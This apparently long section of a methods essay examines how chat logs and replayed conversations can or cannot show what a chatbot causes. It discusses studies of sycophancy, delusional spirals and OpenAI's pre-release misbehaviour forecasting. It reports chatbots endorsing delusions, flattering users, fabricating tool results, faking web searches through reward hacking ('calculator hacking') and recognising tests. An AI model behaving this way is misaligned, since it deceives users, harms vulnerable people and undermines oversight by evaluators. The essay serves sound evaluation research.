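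There is a good argument that the logs alone can separate the model's part from the user's when their values conflict. A value they share may have come from the user, but the model can't have copied a value that opposes the user's. When users expressed "deception", usually while trying to get around Claude's safeguards, its responses tended to express "honesty" and "ethical integrity". Those values must have come from something other than the user's message, whether Claude's training or Anthropic's instructions.

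How often Claude resists depends heavily on what people ask. The 3.0% of conversations with strong resistance mostly involved users who wanted harmful or explicit material, and the label covered any conversation in which Claude refused something at any point. If such users left for another chatbot, the rate would fall without any change in Claude. Claude's response can also vary among users who state the same value. When users invoked "creative freedom", Claude often resisted strongly and often supported them strongly, probably because some invoked it for violent content and others for a change of career.

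Huang and colleagues also compared models, using separate samples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Claude 3 Opus. The comparison shows how much the request matters. Opus strongly resisted its users in 9.5% of conversations, about three times as often as 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers then compared the models within creative writing and within software development.

| | Mostly 3.5 Sonnet | 3.7 Sonnet | 3 Opus |
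|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance, all conversations | 3.0% | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Strong resistance, creative writing | 9.4% | 10.5% | 7.9% |
| Strong resistance, software development | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Strong support, all conversations | 27.8% | 28.4% | 43.8% |
| Strong support, creative writing | 40.2% | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| Strong support, software development | 12.5% | 15.6% | 10.2% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that Opus remains more "values-laden" after controlling for the task. In the table, this holds for strong support in creative writing, where Opus leads by about 20 points. But Opus's overall lead in strong resistance reverses in both creative writing and software development, and in software development it also gives strong support less often than the Sonnet models. Opus may still resist more in other tasks. Creative writing made up 15.3% of its conversations, so it can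 account for only about 1.2 points of Opus's 9.5% strong resistance rate, and the rest must come from tasks that the matched comparison leaves out.

Huang and colleagues also matched the clusters loosely. They clustered each sample separately and then paired clusters with similar names, so the three creative writing clusters may hold different mixtures of stories. The Opus sample had only 9,218 conversations after filtering, while the others had about 300,000 each. Its creative writing cluster held about 1,400, few enough that chance could explain much of the gap between 7.9% and 9.4%. Anyone who used Opus at that point had also chosen it over a newer model.

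The researchers make a similar guess about mirroring. Opus mirrored its users less than the other models did on most values, but it mirrored "academic rigor" in 64.0% of the conversations where users expressed it. They suggest that its training may have put intellectual standards ahead of agreement. However, the largest category of Opus conversations was writing academic papers, at 17.2%. Users who want rigorous papers and a model that writes them would produce the same mirroring rate, even if Opus's training had no such effect.

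### Does pushback explain flattery about relationships?

In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic used the logs to explain one behavior, sycophancy. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, so that heavy users would not dominate. About 38,000 of these were requests for personal guidance. The grader found sycophancy in 38% of the guidance conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

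Anthropic attributes the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pushback, since users pushed back in 21% of those conversations compared with 15% elsewhere. But if pushback raises sycophancy from 9% to 18% in every domain, the extra pushback accounts for only about half a point of the 16-point gap between relationships and the overall rate. Because Anthropic's figures are rounded, the exact amount could be between about 0.4 and 0.7 points.

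The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. With pushback in 15% to 21% of conversations, the overall rate should be at least 10%, but Anthropic reports 9%. Rounding alone doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that the 15% weights every domain equally and users push back less in the largest domains, such as health and careers.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that pushback has the same effect on every topic. The published totals are also consistent with a much stronger effect in conversations about relationships. Each row of the table reproduces the 25% for relationships, the 18% with pushback and the 9% without, assuming that relationships make up 12% of the conversations and that users push back as often as Anthropic reports.

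| Relationships, no pushback | Relationships, pushback | Other domains, no pushback | Other domains, pushback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 85% | 9% | 5% |
| 16% | 59% | 8% | 10% |
| 23% | 33% | 7% | 15% |

In the top row, pushback explains the whole gap, because without it Claude is no more sycophantic about relationships than about anything else. But Claude would then have to flatter people less when they argue about their health or career, which is hard to believe. The bottom row is much more plausible because pushback has a similar effect in both groups. In that row, the rate for relationships is already 23% when nobody pushes back. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the four actual rates, or by running a regression on pushback with a separate baseline for each domain.

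Conversations about spirituality are further evidence against pushback as the main cause of sycophancy. They had the highest rate of sycophancy, at 38%, although users pushed back most often about relationships. Something else about these subjects must matter more. In both, Claude often has only the user's account and can check little of it. Anthropic mentions one-sided accounts as part of the difficulty with relationships.

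Even the difference between 18% and 9% may overstate the effect of pushback. One of the grader's criteria was whether Claude held its position when a user challenged it, so conversations with pushback have an extra way to be labeled sycophantic. The direction of influence is also uncertain, since users may push back because of something Claude said earlier. Anthropic used the patterns of pushback to write training scenarios for newer models, and sycophancy fell in later tests, but the researchers say they can't tell how much the new training data contributed.

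### Labels that leak

All these controls depend on labels for what the user wanted, which a grader has to guess from the text. "Was I wrong to shout at him?" may come from someone who wants reassurance or an honest answer, and a grader that has to answer will pick one. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running, where Claude might conclude that someone dislikes running because he asked for book recommendations. A question such as "What did the user want to hear?" invites the same kind of invention, so it would be sensible to let the grader answer that the text doesn't show it.

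The guess becomes even less reliable when the grader can read the response, as Clio's request summaries showed. In *Values in the Wild*, the prompts for labeling users' values and Claude's values both included the whole conversation and specified which side to analyze. In one published example, a WildChat user asks for proof that currency trading violates Islamic law, and the chatbot offers both sides of the debate. When the user insists, the labeler infers religious conviction partly from the way the user corrected "the AI's more nuanced response". That is a reasonable way to read a conversation, but it makes the user's label depend on what the chatbot said.

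A grader that reads both sides of a conversation could mistake what the model did for what the user asked. In an invented example, 1,000 people ask neutral questions about their partners, and the model volunteers a verdict on the partner in 200 of its responses. The grader wrongly concludes that the user asked for a verdict in 80 of those 200 conversations, but in only 40 of the other 800.

Nobody asked for a verdict, and the model gave one 20% of the time. But an analyst who trusts these labels finds that users who asked for a verdict got one 67% of the time (80 of 120), while those who asked neutrally got one 14% of the time (120 of 880). Verdicts then seem to depend strongly on what users ask for, and the model seems to volunteer them less often than it does. Comparing only similar requests would not fix the error, because the grader's labels decide which requests count as similar.

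Having the grader label the request from the user's opening message alone, before it sees any response, keeps the response from influencing that label. But the grader has to know what the user said to judge whether a response is sycophantic, so the user's wording can still influence the response label. For example, a blunt demand for praise may make a polite response seem more sycophantic than it is. Researchers can test for this by attaching the same response to differently worded requests and checking whether the label changes when it shouldn't.

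Leakage also makes it harder to interpret behaviors that appear together. According to Anthropic, an Oxford group that used its tool in 2026 found that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. Either side could be influencing the other. A grader that has just read a warm response may also be quicker to describe the user as happy. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading clusters. Testing the questions on WildChat's public transcripts helped only partly, since some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

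Even with better labels, users would still differ in ways that nobody recorded. How much this matters depends on the outcome being measured. A user's skill or patience can directly affect whether a conversation succeeds, but it can affect the model's first response only through the input the model receives. Two people who send the same words to the same model, with the same system prompt and no stored notes, give it the same input. So if the logs held many identical first messages that users had sent to two models under the same conditions, comparing the first responses could show how the models differ almost as well as an experiment. But people rarely phrase a personal problem in exactly the same words. Identical messages come mostly from templates and automated programs, so they are a poor guide to how a model treats someone asking about a marriage.

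## Who leads whom in a long conversation?

Identical opening messages allow a fair comparison of two models' first replies but not their later ones, because the user writes each later message after reading the model's last reply. The wife who asked how to raise the missed birthday dinner may type "So you think he's selfish?" only because the model has just called him selfish. An analyst who compares models only on conversations containing that question will miss whatever the models did to prompt it.

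An invented example with four-message conversations shows the problem. Two groups of 1,000 wives send the same neutral question, one group to model A and the other to model B. The model replies, the wife writes back, and the model replies again. In its first reply, A calls the husband selfish 60% of the time and B does so 10% of the time. In each group, 200 wives have already made up their minds and ask the model to agree with them whatever it said. The other 800 ask half the time if the model has blamed the husband, and never otherwise. Both models agree with half of the wives who ask, and neither blames a husband in its second reply unless the wife asks.

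| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wives who ask the model to agree | 440 | 240 |
| Wives with whom it agrees in its last message | 220 | 120 |
| Agreement among all 1,000 wives | 22% | 12% |
| Agreement among wives who asked | 50% | 50% |

Since the opening messages were identical, the 10-point gap is due to the models. A's first replies prompted 240 of the 440 requests it received. An analyst who controls for the wife's second message compares 50% with 50% and wrongly concludes that the models behave alike and the wives' requests explain the verdicts. Statisticians call this post-treatment bias, because the analyst controls for something that the treatment (here, the model's first reply) has already changed.

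The control can even reverse the result. Suppose the wives who had made up their minds write more insistently, so that both models agree with 60% of those who ask, and with 30% of the other wives who ask. A still agrees with more wives overall (19% against 13%), but among wives who ask, A now agrees with 44% and B with 55%. This happens because most of the wives who ask B had decided beforehand, while fewer than half of those who ask A had. The analyst is comparing different mixes of wives, and the logs don't record who had decided beforehand.

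Randomized experiments with chatbots run into the same difficulty. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a study that randomly assigns people to a polite or a rude chatbot and then asks about their faith in democratic institutions. A therapist assigned to the rude chatbot soon steers it towards civility, while an internet troll assigned to the same chatbot insults it and the exchange turns vicious. Only the troll has a rude conversation, and people like him may have viewed democracy differently to begin with. Without further assumptions, the experiment shows only the effect of assigning someone to a rude chatbot, not the effect of rudeness itself.

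Fresh and Shin therefore separate several questions that researchers tend to merge. One is about the policy, the rules that govern how the chatbot responds throughout a conversation. In the example with the wives, the difference between 22% and 12% is a policy effect, because it comes from having A rather than B handle the whole exchange. Another question is whether A and B would reply differently to the same three messages. In the example they would not, because the models differ only in what they volunteer at the start. Analysts can estimate the policy effect from logs if they match conversations on the opening message alone and count outcomes over everything that follows. To compare the models on a single reply, they need both models' responses to the same history, which logs almost never contain.

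### Conversations with delusional users

The problem is most serious in very long conversations, where each side has hundreds of chances to influence the other. Some people have developed delusions while using chatbots for weeks or months. Perhaps the user proposes a false belief, the chatbot agrees, and this makes the user more certain. Or these people might have become deluded anyway, and the chatbot only supplied the content of their delusions, as radio and television did for earlier patients.

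*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines such cases using the logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm from chatbot use. Some came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit that supports people in this situation. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. One participant contributed almost a third of the total. Where the logs recorded the model, it was usually OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so we can't use the sample to estimate how often chatbots have this effect.

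The team read the logs and developed 28 codes for what a message does, with separate codes for users and chatbots. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message on each code from 0 to 10, with the three preceding messages as context. On a test set of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of three human raters 78% of the time, but the raters rejected 39% of the codes it had applied. By Gemini's count, users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. In 21.2% of chatbot messages, the chatbot implied that it was sentient, and in 37.5% it told the user that they or their ideas had grand importance.

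Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The chatbot may be following the user, but the count starts at the user's message, which may itself have been a reply to something affectionate from the chatbot. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached to the chatbot may have both talked longer and expressed romantic interest.

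The researchers' case summaries show that either side could start. One user came to believe they could see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. Another asked for mind-blowing insights into reality, and the chatbot came up with a "Stillness Wave Theory" that they developed together. A third gave the chatbot long texts about AI consciousness. A fourth presented articles and friends' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, but the chatbot dismissed them.

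### Measuring influence between turns

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, tries to measure how much each side drives the other. It used 390,447 messages from 19 people's conversations with chatbots. A language model labeled 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as endorsing a delusion. The difference is weak evidence of who led, since a user can state a belief once and the chatbot can elaborate on it for ten replies.

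The researchers therefore modeled how earlier messages predict later ones. For a user's message, their equation is

log-odds of a delusion = baseline + β₁ × z₁ + β₂ × z₂

where z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier messages and z₂ that of the user's own. Each delusional message adds 1 to the relevant z. At every turn the total then shrinks by a constant fraction, so old messages gradually stop mattering. The weights β and the rates of decay come from the data. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. The estimates for an average participant imply the following effects of a single delusional message, counted in the messages of whichever side it influences.

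| Direction of influence | Odds of a delusion, next message | Third message | Fifth message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.1 | × 1.0 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | × 1.1 | × 1.0 |
| User to own later messages | × 2.1 | × 1.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | × 2.6 | × 1.7 | × 1.4 |

Users have the strongest immediate effect, but it is almost gone by the chatbot's third reply. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages lasts longest, and it adds up because the chatbot produces so many delusional messages. Averaged over the logs, the chatbot's earlier messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. Mehta and colleagues conclude that people set off sharp rises in delusion and the chatbot keeps the delusion going. They also suggest that public discussion overstates the role of sycophancy, since the chatbot's consistency with its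 own earlier replies mattered more than its echoing of the user.

The equation fitted the data much worse when the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user. The chatbot's past messages therefore help predict the user's next message, even when the equation already includes the user's own past. Economists call this Granger causality. It is better evidence of influence than a simple correlation, but something unrecorded could still affect both the user and the chatbot. The researchers acknowledge this and add that an experiment on real people would be unethical.

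The user's conviction is an obvious candidate. A man might believe for an entire evening that he has invented faster-than-light travel, but mostly write messages like "go on" or "what would the engine look like?" Few of his messages would be labeled delusional, while many of the chatbot's would be. In the equation, the chatbot would then appear to sustain the delusion by itself, although he was asking for it in every message.

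The labels could also exaggerate influence between neighboring messages, because the grader saw the three previous messages along with each one it judged, and a harmless message may look more delusional when it follows a delusional one. Human raters rejected about a third of the user messages that the grader had labeled delusional, but the equation treats every label as correct. Nearly all the known users in the sample talked mostly to GPT-4o. The study can therefore show that the chatbot's messages mattered within these conversations, but not that another model would have behaved differently, so it doesn't establish that the pattern was model-driven.

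*The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that the user's latest message was the best predictor of how close a model would be to its usual persona, the helpful assistant, in its next reply. The paper measures this closeness along a direction in the model's internal activity. Embeddings of the latest message predicted the model's position on this axis better than its previous position did. Bounded tasks, such as technical questions and how-to requests, kept the model in its usual persona. The model drifted from this persona when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed it to reflect on its own workings, or asked for creative writing in a particular voice.

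The two results can both be true, since they measure different things in different conversations, and they could even describe the same process. If a user sends one emotional message after another, the model may drift in response to each one separately, and its replies will look consistent from turn to turn. But a message that predicts drift may not be what started it, because, as *The Assistant Axis* acknowledges, the user's message depends on the conversation so far. For example, someone may open up about their loneliness because the previous reply invited it.

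### Escalation in everyday conversations

The delusion studies cover 19 extreme cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at how common similar patterns are in ordinary use. They ran Clio, Anthropic's clustering tool, on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could "disempower" users, which they define as leading them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't reflect their values. They measured the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what the user did afterwards.

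Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or made up information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. These combined rates reflect both Claude's behavior and users' behavior. The scale for false beliefs mostly describes what Claude does, such as failing to challenge a misperception. The severe level of the scale for moral judgments describes a user who "systematically outsources moral judgment". A better model could greatly lower the rate of confirmed delusions, but people might still ask it to judge their partners.

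Sharma and colleagues also found that most conversations that could distort beliefs escalated, with users seeking confirmation, Claude giving it, and users building on it. In one cluster, people moved from early suspicions to elaborate theories about stalkers and intelligence agencies while Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Conversations about moral judgments mostly stayed at the same level, with users repeatedly asking for verdicts. The figures on escalation are rough because Claude coded cluster descriptions, not individual transcripts, and the analysis counted every conversation in a cluster as escalating if users were described as escalating. The researchers also warn that summaries sometimes misrepresented the conversations.

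Claude.ai doesn't normally keep data long enough to study the trend over time, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers applied the same classifier to every month, so a change of classifier can't explain the increase.

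A change of topics can explain only part of the increase. The six riskiest topics grew as a share of the rated conversations, but the rate within them rose too. The rest of the increase could come from the new models or from different users within each topic. Signs of user vulnerability also became more common. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or that the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer failed coding sessions to complain about, and personal conversations become a larger share of the rated conversations.

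Sharma and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the increase to any single cause. The timing suggests that the new models played a part, but the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release. This is evidence against the release as the only cause, but the models may still have contributed, because a new model can also change who uses the service. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with disempowerment potential, and some may return for such conversations. Sharma and colleagues expect this kind of self-selection to contribute to differences between companies' chatbots as well.

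### Changing one side at a time

Researchers can test influence more directly by changing one side of the conversation and letting the other respond. Doing this to vulnerable people would be dangerous, so *AI Psychosis* used simulated users. For each Reddit user in its sample, a small language model received five of that person's posts and imitated their style through 34 turns with a chatbot. The chatbots were GPT-5 and small versions of Llama and Qwen. A classifier scored each turn for delusion-related language. The scores rose steadily when the simulated user was based on someone from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and stayed flat or fell when the person came from forums on subjects like cooking.

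That comparison changes the users and keeps the chatbots the same. The researchers then made the chatbots' replies depend on the current score, and the increase shrank substantially, so both the users' histories and the replies mattered. The main doubt is that a language model imitating a worried person may follow the chatbot's lead more readily than the person would. The classifier had also learned to tell posts in delusion-related forums from other posts, so calm talk about paranoia might raise the score too. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that tests should use long, realistic conversations from vulnerable people, because general chat logs don't cover these dynamics.

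OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial with real people, though not deluded ones. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The trial varied the chatbot's mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and the kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). It therefore varied a feature of the product and a feature of the request separately, which isn't possible with logs. According to the companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), the researchers registered their questions in advance and measured loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use with standard questionnaires.

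Compared with open-ended conversations, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whatever the mode or type of conversation. Participants in the trial chose how much to chat, so this is a correlation like those in the logs. It fits with Moore and colleagues' finding that emotionally charged conversations run longer, but we can't tell from either study whether heavy use did the harm or people who were already struggling talked more.

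### Who spoke first

The order of turns can show who first raised a claim if the transcript is complete, but often it isn't. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, in which regenerating a reply or editing an earlier message starts a new branch, and Moore and colleagues had to choose one branch for their analysis. A user who regenerated a reply five times until the chatbot agreed could look, in the chosen branch, like someone whose chatbot agreed immediately. Users can also carry claims from one conversation to another. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual text to preserve its personality and then pasted the text into new chats, where the user appears to have introduced words that the chatbot wrote. Mehta and colleagues' equation also misses influence carried between conversations, because it resets all influence to zero when a new one begins.

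Even a complete log shows only how a conversation went with one model, not how it would have gone with another. A man might ask whether the van outside his house is spying on him. If one chatbot says his suspicions are justified, he may be certain of a plot an hour later. If another asks who else on the street might own a van, he may drop the subject. He raised the suspicion in both conversations, and the difference in outcome came from the chatbot's reply.

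Comparing many conversations doesn't solve this by itself. *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020) examines the problem for agents who each handle many conversations. Agents' results reflect both their own habits and the circumstances of the conversations they receive. Assigning conversations at random would remove this bias, but real services seldom do so. People usually choose which chatbot to talk to, and the man with the van may have chosen his because it had agreed with him before.

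## What does replaying the same conversations with another model show?

A company that holds a conversation log can rerun a single reply, though not the whole exchange with the user. It keeps the log up to one of the user's messages and has another model answer. If it does this with many thousands of conversations and the two models behave differently, the users' messages can't be the reason, because both models received the same text.

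Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a detailed test of this method in June 2026, under the name Deployment Simulation. They wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave in real use. Standard safety tests are a poor guide to that because their designers often choose prompts that are likely to make a model fail. Models can also often recognize tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, and it labeled almost all the conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

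### The five steps

The researchers start with recent conversations between users and a deployed model, Y. They pick user messages at random, each with an equal chance, and keep the prefix, which is the conversation up to and including the chosen message. If they pick the wife's third message about the missed birthday dinner, the prefix holds her three messages and Y's first two replies. Software removes identifying details first. In the main study, they used only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business customers, employees, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

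In the second step, the unreleased model, X, writes only the next reply to each prefix, in a setting that resembles the real product as closely as possible. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their estimates.

In the third step, an audit, an automated pipeline searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. Larger samples allow it to find rarer kinds. According to OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs in one in ten million conversations would probably not turn up in a sample of a million.

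Next, the researchers add any new misbehavior to their list and write a grader prompt for each entry. They freeze the prompts because changing a grader can make a falling rate look like a rising one, as in the invented example with the faulty flattery grader. The forecast for each entry is the share of X's replies that its grader flags.

If the company releases X, the researchers run the same graders on X's real conversations. They check whether the list missed an important kind of misbehavior, whether each rate changed in the direction they forecast, and how close each forecast was to the real rate.

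### What the simulated rate estimates

Williams and colleagues write the simulated rate as r(X → Y). The arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the model whose traffic supplied the prefixes. In terms of the earlier formula with shares and rates,

r(X → Y) = Σₕ (share of prefix h in Y's traffic) × (probability that X misbehaves after h)

r(X) = Σₕ (share of prefix h in X's traffic) × (probability that X misbehaves after h)

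The second line is the rate X will have after release, and the forecast uses the first line to estimate it. The two rates are equal if people bring X the same conversations they brought Y.

In the invented company whose chatbot flattered users, replaying the old traffic with the new model would give a rate of 4.0%, one of the two figures missing from the logs. This would be a poor forecast, because the real rate after release was 8.5%. But the forecast failed only because users asked for more advice. The replay would still correctly measure the model's effect on the old traffic, a fall of 1.6 points. After the release, the company could replay the new traffic with the old model to get the other missing figure, 11.0%.

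The prefixes also contain Y's own earlier replies, which limits what a replay can find. Suppose that model B from the example of the thousand wives is already deployed, and its maker replays the conversations with model A. In the first reply, A calls the husband selfish 60% of the time and B 10%. In the second reply, both models agree with 12% of the wives, because the wives' second messages are reactions to B. Over both replies, the rate is 36% for A in the replay and 11% for B.

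When A is deployed, its blunt first replies prompt more wives to ask for agreement. A agrees with 22% of them in its second reply, and its rate over both replies is 41%. The replay shows 25 of the 30 percentage points between the models. The other five depend on what people type after reading A's verdict, so a replay captures only part of what Fresh and Shin call the policy effect.

### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehavior

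Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 each came from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. The researchers could therefore forecast three new models, each from its predecessor's conversations.

GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation on 20 categories. Eleven concern content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as hateful or sexual material, help with violent crime, and replies that reinforce delusions or encourage users to depend on the chatbot. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as when the model invents a tool's results or falsely says that it is working in the background. For the honesty categories, the grader could also read the replying model's private reasoning.

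All these behaviors are rare. For GPT-5.4, the rates after release ranged from 2 per 100,000 replies, for remarking in its reasoning that it is being tested, to 322 per 100,000, for presenting as true something that its reasoning indicates is false.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses, forecasts and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and, on 20 April, registered the new forecasts used in their main analysis. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the following day. This is a reasonable safeguard, although readers have to take the team's word for it.

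### Which way the rates moved

Before a release, OpenAI usually tests a model on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues used this test as a baseline for the nine categories of disallowed content it covers. Over the three releases, the real rate in these categories changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

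Half of the baseline's six misses concern extremism. The difficult prompts drew no extremist content from any of the models, so the baseline could not predict a rise or a fall, and Williams and colleagues counted these three ties as misses. The simulation got all three right, but each time on a difference of about half a case per 100,000 replies, so luck may have helped. Without extremism, the simulation gets 9 of 10 right and the baseline gets 7.

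Among the larger changes, the simulation was wrong only about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which it forecast would become rarer but which rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000. With smaller changes included, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. For GPT-5.4, the only release with blind forecasts, both methods were right about the direction in 7 of 9 categories. On the four larger changes in that release, the simulation was right every time and the difficult prompts twice.

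OpenAI had also published forecasts in advance in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release. These forecasts came from an earlier version of the pipeline and did worse. They predicted the right direction of change in only 4 of the same 9 categories, compared with the rates that Williams and colleagues later measured. For example, OpenAI forecast that hateful content would fall from 27 to 20 per 100,000 replies, but the later measurements show a rise from 18 to 39. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, as their different starting points show.

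OpenAI concluded in that document that the release was unlikely to bring very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior. The rates of hateful content, extremism and encouragement of emotional dependence then more than doubled, though each stayed below 40 per 100,000.

### Did the forecasts beat a simpler guess?

Across all 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, the forecast would typically be about 15 or 7.

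The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the categories' rates differ so much that any forecast that ranks them roughly right will correlate strongly with the outcome. Fabricated facts were more than 50 times as common as self-harm violations with GPT-5.2 and more than 80 times as common with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2.

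Williams and colleagues had registered that second forecast as the baseline for their main hypothesis. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p, and graders flag K of N replies, then

score = −[K × log p + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a forecast close to zero scores poorly if many cases then occur. To compare two sets of forecasts, the researchers took the difference in score for each of the 20 categories and averaged the differences. If neither set were better, each difference would be equally likely to favor either set. The test therefore flips the signs of the 20 differences in every possible combination, more than a million in all, and counts how often the average favors the simulation at least as much as the observed average did.

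The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. The study therefore does not support the claim that the simulation beats that rate (p = 0.66).

A few common behaviors determine that average. The simulation forecast 127 fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 322, much closer to GPT-5.2's 268. The simulation did predict the threefold rise in lying about tools, from 65 to 207, with a forecast of 198. These two results almost cancel out, and most of the simulation's remaining disadvantage comes from calculator hacking.

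Williams and colleagues give two explanations for the failed test. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so the old rate was already a good prediction there, and their pipeline has a fixed bias that matters most where the rate changed little. In support, they report that the simulation came closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only 3 of the other 9.

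This split favors the simulation. In every category that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the old rate is by definition wrong by at least that factor, while the simulation's error can be smaller. Also, no one knows before a release which categories will change. The explanation may well be right, but the 8 of 11 result can't replace the test the researchers had registered.

Their second hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast rates better than the difficult prompts. To turn test scores into rates, they fitted a line for each category through the results of three earlier models. After seeing the outcomes, they found a programming error in these estimates, and correcting it strengthened the difficult-prompt baseline. They also found that they had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better on the first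 hypothesis.

| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Better than the previous model's rate | Better than the difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 categories, p = 0.64 | 7 of 9 categories, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues say that the last figure should not count as confirmation, even though it falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. They are right, and they deserve credit for publishing all three rows. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported that the simulation was right 92% of the time (12 of 13) and the standard tests 54% (7 of 13), but not that the simulation had failed to beat the previous model's rate.

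### Calculator hacking

The third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would introduce no new kind of misaligned behavior in ChatGPT. An earlier release, GPT-5.1, had introduced calculator hacking, the pretended web searches described above. For example, a user who asked how much a 4% rise would add to the rent might have thought ChatGPT had looked something up, when it had only used its browser to multiply two numbers.

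OpenAI had already described the behavior in a December 2025 post on what it called production evaluations, the research behind the forecasts in the GPT-5.4 system card. The system card lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviors that this research found in GPT-5.1. OpenAI also classes it as reward hacking, which means that a model has learned in training to get a high score without doing what its trainers intended. That would mean the behavior originated in GPT-5.1's training. Williams and colleagues also call it reward hacking, but they don't explain what in the training rewarded it.

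Replaying GPT-5's conversations using GPT-5.1 showed that an automated audit would have caught GPT-5.1's new behavior before release. This is the clearest case of attribution in the study, because the new model produced the behavior in response to messages people had written to the old one, without new users or new requests. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 did the same at a similar rate on public WildChat conversations, all at least a year and a half older than the model.

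The case is weaker evidence for the audit itself. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking when they ran the replay, and it had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in the study. Williams and colleagues call the result limited evidence, based on one fairly frequent behavior.

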